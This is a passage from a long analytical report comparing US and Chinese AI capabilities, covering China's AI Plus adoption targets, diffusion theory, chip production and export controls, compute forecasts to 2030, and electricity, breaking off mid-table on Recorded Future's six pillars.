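AI Plus is the Chinese government's main policy for spreading AI. In the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the cabinet told provinces and ministries to integrate AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It set three dates:

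- By 2027, the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70%.
- By 2030, their adoption rate should exceed 90%.
- By 2035, China should have fully entered a "smart society".

The State Council doesn't say what these are percentages of. They could be shares of people, households, firms or devices sold. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that there is no guidance on how officials will measure penetration. Elsewhere in the document, the State Council lists internet-connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home appliances and wearables as smart devices. The European standards project SESEC translates the target as covering AI applications "such as" devices and agents, so other things might count too.

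The choice of measure greatly affects the AI adoption rate. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 adults and 100 firms, 900 adults own a phone with an AI assistant, 300 use the assistant in a typical week, and 20 firms run an AI agent. The town's adoption rate is 90% if officials count adults with an assistant on their phone, 30% if they count weekly users, and 20% if they count firms running an agent.

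If owning an AI device counts toward the 2030 target, China can probably reach 90% just by waiting for people to replace their phones. Companies shipped over 100 million AI phones and computers in China in the first half of 2026, according to the figures from the Beijing conference. The government could then announce that it had met the target even if people worked much as they do now. If the target means firms that use agents for real work, reaching 90% would be extraordinary for any country.

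China's 2017 AI plan set a target of over 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030, and officials now put that industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan. China may have met this target four years early, while its best models were still months behind those of the United States.

Chinese ministries have set more concrete goals for factories. Their AI and manufacturing plan, translated by CSET, calls for 1,000 advanced industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical uses for AI. Officials can count all of these, but the totals won't show whether the agents transform Chinese industry or go unused. MERICS's *China's next five-year bet* proposes a better test, whether output per worker rises in each industry.

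The policy could still have an effect despite its unclear targets. The State Council also told officials to set up pilot sites, use public money and procurement to support AI, and tolerate some failed experiments. A scholar interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School argues that China has the system needed to spread AI through the physical economy. Local governments act on Beijing's guidance, state investors fund firms that apply AI, and large manufacturers are willing to try robots and agents on the factory floor.

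That system can also waste a lot of money. Matt Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* finds sensible goals, such as more AI-assisted medical diagnosis, next to questionable ones, such as AI for philosophy research and "spiritual comfort". Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* warns that local governments are short of cash and may all pay for the same projects. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that Beijing's support can keep state-owned firms' poor products alive, and that other companies won't want to adopt them.

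### Jeffrey Ding's theory

The best-known argument that wide use matters comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. His theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding says that these technologies keep improving for a long time, find uses in many industries, and raise productivity only with the help of other inventions. Electricity did little for productivity until engineers improved power generation, owners reorganised their factories and manufacturers invented appliances such as the refrigerator.

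Ding argues that a country can invent a technology first and gain little from it, because most of the benefit comes from thousands of changes in ordinary firms, and those firms need people who know how to make the changes. He therefore expects the country that spreads a general-purpose technology fastest to pull ahead in productivity, and later in power.

Ding (2024), in *The Innovation Fallacy*, bases this argument on two industrial revolutions. For the first (roughly 1780 to 1840), Ding cites economic historians who give more weight to the spread of iron machinery across many industries than to the usual explanation for Britain's rise, the invention of new cotton-spinning machines. Britain's rivals had better higher education for scientists and engineers, but Britain's mechanics' institutes and similar bodies taught basic technical knowledge to many more people.

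The second industrial revolution lasted from about 1870 to 1914. The United States used machine tools and interchangeable parts in almost every branch of industry, though it did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 it had more than twice as much machine power per factory worker as Britain or Germany. Land-grant colleges and technical institutes trained many competent engineers, and standard screw threads let firms use one another's parts.

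Two cases are little evidence for a theory about the rise of great powers, and each has other possible explanations. The United States, for example, also had a huge home market and plenty of raw materials. But the cases show that a country can become the leading economy without leading at the technical frontier. A country slightly behind in AI could in principle do the same.

AI could also differ from earlier technologies such as the electric motor, because AI models can help to build their successors. Ding is sceptical of claims that AI is exceptional, noting that people in every generation tend to think they live at a uniquely important moment.

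Time is a bigger problem with using the theory to judge 2030. Ding expects AI to spread gradually over decades, and he calls the process a "diffusion marathon" in a South China Morning Post interview reproduced in *China vs. USA* (2026). The end of 2030 will be only eight years after the launch of ChatGPT, so even if Ding is right, the effects on national power may not be visible by then.

### Has China been good at spreading technology?

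Ding thinks his theory favours the United States, though it might seem to favour China. He makes the same argument in an interview with The Wire China. The table combines figures from his two essays and the *Foreign Affairs* essay.

| Measure | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using cloud computing | 2018 | over 85% | less than half the US rate |
| World rank for access to and use of digital technology | published 2024 | 16th | 83rd |
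| Papers on AI that universities and companies wrote together | 2015–2019 | more than twice China's number | – |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference | published 2024 | 159 | 29 |
| The same measure | 2023–2024 | 150 | 38 |
| New doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 2022 | about 34,000 | about 50,000 |

Cloud computing matters because firms can add AI to software that already holds their data. The *Foreign Affairs* essay puts the US market for business software, such as customer databases, at about ten times the size of China's. The US economy is less than twice as large as China's, so American firms spend far more on such software relative to the size of their economy.

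After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, many Chinese hospitals, state companies and local governments announced that they were using it. According to the essay, analysts found a few months later that the use was limited and shallow. Many institutions had bought stand-alone machines with the model installed instead of connecting it to their own systems. Some small hospitals had no systems that could supply it with data, and many rural ones still kept patient records on paper. Country B had the same problem in the earlier example. In the United States, 95% of doctors use electronic records.

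The government has also hindered adoption. Ding says that rules on keeping data inside China, along with internet censorship, made it hard for small firms to use foreign cloud services, and that state companies were reluctant to give their data to outside providers. In April 2023, regulators proposed requiring developers to verify that their training data was true, which would be almost impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. They later relaxed some of these rules.

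This evidence isn't conclusive, and much of it is old. Ding's figure that 5% of small Chinese firms used cloud hosting is from 2013, and the figure that fewer than a tenth had started to use data to improve their operations is from 2020. The newer count of universities shows China catching up, from 29 against 159 for the United States to 38 against 150. That measure is also crude, since a university with one published researcher counts as much as one with a hundred. The *Foreign Affairs* essay uses several of the same statistics as Ding, so it shouldn't count as independent support.

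China has also spread some technologies very quickly, as Ding acknowledges. Mobile payments and high-speed rail are the usual examples. Payments spread through phone apps that people already used, and consumer AI could spread the same way. According to OhmyNews, Alibaba's Qwen app can already order food, shop and book flights through the company's other services. Doubao processed 63 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and 180 trillion a day in June 2026.

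China may do well at AI adoption where one large company can reach hundreds of millions of people at once, but poorly where millions of small firms must first reorganise their records. Adoption by small firms probably matters more for productivity.

### Two strategies, and Zilan Qian's objection

*Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), by the US bank JPMorganChase, describes a US strategy that concentrates on the frontier, with the most advanced chips, the best models and abundant private capital. It describes a Chinese strategy centred on deployment, meaning fast adoption at home, cheap models that are good enough, and exports of Chinese technology to developing countries. The United States is betting that the best models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting that wide use and AI in physical products will matter more in the end.

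The analysts conclude that the United States has a meaningful overall lead, but China is gaining in the areas that are hardest to reverse. They compare seven areas, including energy, finance and military use, and say that their ratings are qualitative judgements.

The contrast between the two strategies is useful but slightly oversimplified. Chinese companies also want to build the best models, and the State Council's AI Plus document calls for scientific breakthroughs as well as adoption. American companies also sell AI to offices and factories worldwide. More importantly, adoption figures don't yet show that China's strategy has worked.

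Zilan Qian, the GovAI researcher whose December 2026 essay came up in an earlier section, makes a more general version of this point. She was responding to people who say the United States can't slow down its AI development because China would overtake it. She thinks they base this on six beliefs about China, three about what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data) and three about what comes out of it (sales, the use of open-weight models, and adoption). She argues that each belief is either irrelevant to progress at the frontier or poorly informed, and that people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture.

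She first considers talent. Well-known researchers have returned to China, including the heads of AI at Moonshot and Tencent. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as US labs and have less compute for experiments. The retention figure is good evidence against a mass return, but it leaves out researchers who never went abroad. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and that more and more of them are staying to work there.

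China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China produces less per person. Electricity per person doesn't seem relevant to data centres, because the power they need doesn't depend on population. Her stronger reply is that more power is of little use to a country short of advanced chips.

On data, Qian points out that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and that companies such as Tencent keep their platforms closed to outsiders. Chinese and American labs therefore begin with much the same text from the internet. Developers also now rely less on this kind of raw data. She cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis for how OpenAI and Anthropic together use their compute:

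| Use of compute | Early 2024 | Late 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which a model learns from a mass of text | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training, in which it learns to do tasks well | 5% | 55% |

Post-training needs specialised data, such as expert examples and practice tasks, and China's industry for producing it is at an early stage. China's huge number of AI users is less likely to give it better models than is commonly thought, because most of their conversations are not data of this kind.

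Qian and Ding are answering different questions, so someone could agree with both. Qian asks whether China could take the lead at the frontier if US companies slowed down, and adoption gives little reason to think it could. Ding asks which country will become richer and more powerful over several decades, and adoption may matter most for that. Qian describes the mistake of using evidence about one question to answer the other, such as citing the 90% target as a sign that China's models will soon be the best.

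### Which goals need the best models?

To avoid this confusion, Graham Webster, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, suggests treating a lead as a set of tasks that a particular user can do with one country's models but not the other's (*What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Transpacifica). A user with a very hard problem may only be able to solve it with an American model. A user who needs to run a strong model on their own computers, without the developer's permission, may only be able to get one from China. Both countries can therefore lead at the same time, for different users.

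Some national goals depend on having the best models. In hacking, for example, the side with the better model can find software flaws first. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) names cybersecurity as the main case today and lists biology, codebreaking, electronic warfare and materials science as likely to follow. In most of these fields, a few hundred specialists with the best model could be enough, and wide use of AI by other workers would matter little.

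But making a discovery first doesn't by itself make a country more powerful. The *Foreign Affairs* article calls leadership at the frontier "essential but insufficient" and argues that discoveries will soon spread to rivals, so the US government has only a short time to turn each one into a working defence or weapon. A seven-month lead is of little use if a government takes two years to buy new software.

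Higher productivity across the economy depends much more on wide use. The gain is roughly the share of workers who use AI multiplied by how much it helps each of them. Suppose the best US model saves a worker five hours a week and the best Chinese model saves four. If 40% of American workers use AI, the average saving across all workers is two hours. China reaches the same average if half of its workers use AI, so a 25% larger share of users makes up for a model that saves 20% less time.

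Wide use can make up for a weaker model only on tasks that model can do. As the previous section showed, both countries' models can do a growing share of ordinary work, which makes it easier for wide use to compensate. On current evidence, though, Chinese firms don't clearly use AI more widely than American firms. China could catch up this way but hasn't yet done so.

A country can gain influence abroad without having the very best models or wide use at home. A government that wants its own national model needs one that is good, cheap and open. For that purpose, a Chinese model that is seven months behind can already be a better choice than a closed American one, because the American company won't share the weights. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the US bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

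Wide use could also help China reach the frontier if it brought in money and data to build better models. JPMorganChase's analysts include this feedback loop in their account of how the AI industry works. So far the loop is weak in China. According to 80,000 Hours, the country's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Serving more users also takes up chips that these companies need for training.

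## How much computing power will China have by 2030?

While a company is using a chip to answer users' questions, it can't use that chip for research. Training a flagship model occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and before that researchers run many smaller experiments to find out which training methods work. Customers expect answers within seconds, so a company short of chips will usually postpone experiments before it turns customers away. It may not notice the effect on its research until its next model comes out.

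A shortage of compute hurts research disproportionately, because developers also need chips to serve their users. Suppose a US developer has 1,000,000 chips, a Chinese developer has 250,000, and each needs 200,000 to serve its users. The US developer has 800,000 left for training and experiments, and the Chinese one has 50,000, so a fourfold gap in total compute becomes a 16-fold gap in research compute. The Chinese developer could raise its prices to reduce demand, but in a price war its users would move to a rival. Publishing its weights helps a little, because other companies can then serve the model on their own chips.

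### Who has the chips

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it left out smuggled chips.

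Leading developers probably use less than half of all AI compute, so national totals don't show how much they have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the electric power of its data centres. That is nearly as much as all the chips in China at the end of 2025, which came to roughly two million H100-equivalents if smuggled chips were about a third of the total, as Epoch AI estimates.

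The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as well as those China makes, imports with a US licence, or smuggles. Its figure for 2026 is 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report.

China's domestic production is mostly Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of the estimate's range. Feith's congressional testimony, published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, used lower estimates from the Institute for Progress, which put Huawei's output at 1–2% of US production. The two comparisons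 use different units and different US totals, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Permitted imports are harder to estimate. Since January 2026 the US government has considered licences for Nvidia's H200, which does about as much arithmetic as an H100 but has faster memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Actual imports have probably been much smaller. Chinese customs officials at first blocked the chips, according to reports cited by TIME. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, a column by the investor Shayne Heffernan, reports that Chinese regulators have also told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company had "largely conceded"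 the Chinese market.

Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate is based on public indictments and journalists' reports, and counts only chips that physically entered China. Trade records are also consistent with smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

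Of China's sources of compute, the amount it rents is the least certain. Cloud companies don't publish the figure, so *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to nine million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress estimates about one million in 2026. If the true figure is near the upper bound, the usual estimates of China's compute are far too low.

### What limits Chinese chip production

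An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, feeds it data. Huawei designs its chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, now has to make most of their logic dies.

SMIC's first problem is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. It doesn't have ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older ones and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns, which is slow and expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, since China probably won't have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before then. Chinese machines lag even in older technology. A Shanghai company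 announced a less advanced lithography tool in 2023, but according to Heffernan no chipmaker has put it into use.

Huawei can get around the density limit by using larger dies or putting more of them in one package, but Nvidia does the same with denser dies. On paper, Nvidia's B300 does about seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950, and in 2027 Nvidia's best chip should do about 17.5 times as much as Huawei's. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies vertically, but its first Ascend chip of that kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. In September, Huawei brought forward parts of its roadmap, and one chip is now due three quarters earlier than planned. Somala and Bye (2026) considered the faster schedule in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and still thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030.

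Larger dies run into the second problem, yield, which is the share of dies that work. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its size:

yield = e^(−dA),

where A is the die's area and d is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre AI die would have a yield of 12%. The formula also explains a strange choice by Huawei, whose newest chip has less silicon than the one before it. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, the yield rises from 18% to 35%, so each wafer gives about twice as much working silicon.

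Heffernan cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres is 26%, compared with 90% at TSMC. If that is right, SMIC has to process about three and a half wafers to get as many working dies as TSMC gets from one.

HBM is currently the tightest limit. Before US controls on HBM took effect in January 2025, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will use up its share in 2026. The table gives Epoch AI's estimate of the chips Huawei will build this year. The last column converts them into H100-equivalents using Epoch AI's performance figures.

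| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper, slower memory that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **880,000** |

More than 40% of Huawei's 2026 compute depends on foreign memory, most of it from a stockpile that Huawei can't legally rebuild. About three-quarters of the remaining compute comes from the 950PR, a chip with slow memory. Slow memory matters less when a model processes a prompt, because that work is mostly arithmetic. It matters more when the model generates an answer, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory and spends much of its time waiting for them. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for processing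 prompts and saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. Epoch AI's forecast uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei would have to share this HBM with other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba.

Poor software can waste most of a chip's computing power. On the same Nvidia hardware, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which companies have tested and improved for many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia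 chips.

This may be the easiest of the four limits to overcome. Chinese developers have a strong incentive to fix the bugs they find because they can't easily buy other chips. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is again moving its software to Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, but would train on Chinese ones at extra cost when they had to.

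Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, and Huawei plans to ship one this year that links up to 8,192. Not every pair of chips in Huawei's system can exchange data at full speed, so its performance depends on software that keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei's 950DT may already match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, according to Epoch AI, which assumes prices of about $20,000 and $40,000. That makes Ascend chips more competitive for serving users than for training.

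### Export controls in 2025 and 2026

US export policy has changed direction several times since the start of 2025. That January, under the outgoing Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule revised the limits on chips and also covered the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* criticised that decision as buying time without a strategy.

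In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls by agreeing to consider licences for chips such as the H200 case by case, where it had normally refused them (BIS, 2026). Among other conditions, shipments to China could not exceed 50% of the volume sold to US customers for use in the United States. Sellers also had to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones, and buyers had to screen anyone using the chips remotely. In the same month Congress was considering limits on remote access, and *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes the two developments as sending mixed signals about what Washington wanted.

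How much the H200 matters depends on whether many older chips can replace fewer new ones. The Institute for Progress argued that they largely can, and estimated that Chinese labs using chips of the H100 and H200 generation could build training computers as capable as American ones for about 50% more money. It also expected H200 sales to add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's chips, because Huawei can't meet Chinese demand.

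Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad had grown through a gap in US export rules. From 2023, exporters could not send advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not clearly cover a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold Chinese companies time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

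The government closed this gap in two steps. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed a licence (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A much broader rule took effect on 19 November, which BIS (2026) said would stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls.

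Under the new rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to use advanced US chips if it gives a Chinese company access to more compute than about 750 H100s provide. Linked data centres count together towards this limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, except for qualifying American companies. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Contract chipmakers have fewer ways to show that an unapproved customer's advanced chip falls outside the controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That should make it harder to obtain wafers through an intermediary, as Huawei did in 2024 with about $500 million of wafers from TSMC.

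The threshold is less than 0.05% of the compute OpenAI had. A Chinese company might still be able to rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. Those chips would help it serve users and run small experiments, but it couldn't use them to train a large model.

Evidence of the early effects comes mainly from a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released instead. One source attributed the delay partly to US companies' defences against distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's answers. The same source said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. GLM-5.5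 was already late when the rule took effect, so the rule can't explain the whole delay. Tom's Hardware blamed the delay on a chip shortage, which the Reuters story doesn't quite support.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its compute and prefers providers abroad. If it loses that access completely, it expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to about the middle of 2027. A twelve-month interval would add three months to Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as good as before, because a company is on average half an interval past its last release. China's lag would grow by less, since other Chinese companies release models in between.

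Companies that already provide such computing have 90 days to get licences, so the full effect won't be visible until after mid-February 2027. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe, but the rule applies there too. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries. Much of the outcome will depend on enforcement. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that data centres must now identify their end users, but companies can try to hide their Chinese owners.

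The companies involved have an interest in this debate. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, has called for tighter controls on compute. It describes one future in which democracies have a commanding lead by 2028 and another in which China is close behind.

### Forecasts to 2030

The forecasts for China's compute cover different things, and most of the differences between them come from their assumptions. The first four rows of the table are from Epoch AI and cover what Huawei makes in a single year. The last row is the Institute for Progress's forecast of all the compute Chinese companies will be able to use.

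| Date | What the forecast counts | Main assumption | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Huawei's output | Foreign memory stockpile and some smuggling | 0.88 million |
| 2028 | Huawei's output | Only Chinese-made HBM | about 1 million |
| 2028 | Huawei's output | Smuggled HBM equal to ten times domestic supply | about 11 million |
| 2030 | Huawei's output | 18 times as much HBM wafer capacity as at the end of 2026 | 12–18 million |
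| End of 2027 | All compute, including chips rented abroad | Renting abroad grows to 2.8 million | 8.8 million |

In the domestic case, Huawei's output barely grows between 2026 and 2028 because new Chinese memory only replaces the stockpile. Nvidia's output would rise from 23 million to nearly 100 million over the same period, so Huawei's would fall to about 1% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI splits the gap into memory supply and computing power per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, for a total gap of almost 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to nine times, so the total gap is still about 100 times.

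Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which matters most when models answer users. Huawei's output with Chinese HBM alone would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Smuggling on the scale shown in the table would cost Huawei over $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls it implausible.

The forecast of 8.8 million H100-equivalents predates the November rule, which targets rented compute, the source that was expected to grow fastest. Without any rented compute, the total would be 6 million. About 5.7 million of the 8.8 million (65%) would come from US-designed chips, including 2.8 million that would be rented. Losing the rented compute would therefore leave China with nearly 3 million H100-equivalents of imported or smuggled American chips inside its borders.

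On these figures, China would have roughly 10 million to 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, leaving out any imports or smuggling after 2027 and assuming that no chips wear out. It would already have 6 million at the end of 2027. If Huawei's output then stalled at 1 million a year, Huawei would add 3 million by the end of 2030. If its output instead rose to perhaps 4 million in 2029 and 18 million in 2030, it would add 23 million. Epoch AI expects other Chinese designers to get about a third of CXMT's HBM by 2028, so they might add half as much again as Huawei.

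Suppose Nvidia's output doubled in 2027, reached 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and then stopped growing, and that 72% of it went to the United States. The US would gain about 265 million H100-equivalents from 2026 to 2030, seven to 25 times China's total. These assumptions favour China, since Nvidia's output will probably keep growing and Google and others also make AI chips. Even so, the best case for China leaves the gap about as wide as it is today. Large imports of American chips could narrow it, so the forecast depends as much on US policy as on what Huawei does.

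### What a compute deficit means in months

A simple formula converts a compute deficit into a lag. Let g be the factor by which effective training compute at the frontier grows each year, counting both extra chips and more efficient training methods. If the leader has D times as much as the follower, the lag is the time the leader took to grow by a factor of D. That is the t for which g^t = D, so

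lag in years = ln D / ln g.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the US has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which alone would imply a lead of about 13 months. Those two numbers fit the formula if g is about 13. Older growth rates give a similar answer. *Compute & Hardware*, which collects Epoch AI's figures, estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that the efficiency of training methods doubles every eight months, or grows 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a g of 11 to 14.

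But g could be much lower. The efficiency estimate ranges from five to 14 months per doubling, and Epoch AI found in October that the computing power of new chips had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, g would be about 7. The table compares the two values of g.

| US advantage in compute | Lag if g = 13 | Lag if g = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 8.5 months |
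| 10 times | 11 months | 14 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 17 months |
| 25 times | 15 months | 20 months |
| 100 times | 22 months | 28 months |

Computing power at the frontier grows tenfold in less than a year, so a country with a tenfold deficit is less than a year behind, and a hundredfold deficit only doubles that lag. When growth is slower, the same deficit means a longer lag, because the leader took longer to get from the follower's level to its own.

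The Institute for Progress puts the actual lag of Chinese models at about 6.5 months, which is what the formula gives for a fourfold deficit in computing power. For the estimated 16-fold deficit, the formula gives 13 months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation. Chinese researchers may also be using their chips more efficiently, or the index behind the 6.5-month figure may overstate their models' abilities, as some of the evidence on public benchmarks suggested. The formula can't be used to determine how much each of these contributes.

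The formula also assumes that both sides have equally good training methods. If the leader kept its best methods secret and the follower's were a year behind, a 16-fold deficit in chips would become a 45-fold deficit in effective compute, and the lag at g = 13 would be 18 months instead of 13. Published research and open-weight models narrow the gap in methods. The formula leaves out data, talent, how a country's chips are split among its companies, and what share of them serves users.

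The lag also stays constant only if the deficit does. If the deficit doubled over a year, the lag would grow by a little over three months at g = 13. The rough totals above imply a deficit of between seven and 25 times in 2030, which would mean a lag of nine to 15 months before distillation or anything else reduces it.

### What electricity can offset

China's large electricity supply helps it run the chips it has. One example is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI estimated how much power the site's computers could use by measuring its cooling equipment in satellite images and calculating how much heat it could remove. Epoch AI then checked the estimate against the size of the site's electrical substation and its backup generators.

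*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes Horinger as one of the largest data centres in China by AI computing capacity, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that its chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s and use 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so a Chinese site has only about 40% of the compute of an American site with the same power.

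China has enough electricity to cope with that inefficiency. Running 18 million H100-equivalents, the top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei's output in 2030, would take about 38 gigawatts at Horinger's efficiency, and less with newer chips. That is a lot of power, but Heffernan reports that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. He also estimates that by the end of 2026, all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 will be able to use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity. This supports Qian's point that more power is of little use without more chips.

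Electricity could matter more by limiting the United States. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. At the efficiency of today's Nvidia chips, that would power about 58 million H100-equivalents, more than half of Nvidia's expected output that year. The American loss would be smaller, because some of Nvidia's chips would go to other countries and companies can build their own gas turbines or wait for grid connections. But if power shortages halved the compute American developers could use, their lead would shrink by about three months, according to the formula.

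Heffernan concludes that energy will decide the contest. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues more carefully that China could overtake the United States in compute after 2030, but only if it has built its own extreme ultraviolet machines by then and American developers run short of power. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have those machines before the 2030s. Until then, China's spare electricity mostly lets it run inefficient chips without worrying about the power bill.

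## Why do many analysts expect a close second?

If Chinese developers had only their own chips and research, the compute forecasts for 2030 would put them nine to 15 months behind. Many analysts expect them to stay closer than that but not to take the lead. They argue that a company just behind the leader can copy much of the leader's progress cheaply but can't overtake the leader by copying.

### Recorded Future's six pillars

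Insikt Group, the research division of Recorded Future, published the fullest early assessment in May 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released R1. The group compared China and the United States on six "pillars" of an AI industry.

| Pillar | Verdict in May 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | US ahead overall | Chinese government funds invested about $16 billion a year, but private investment was far larger in the US |
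| Regulation | Slows Chinese products for the public, probably not research | Government testing before release can take months |
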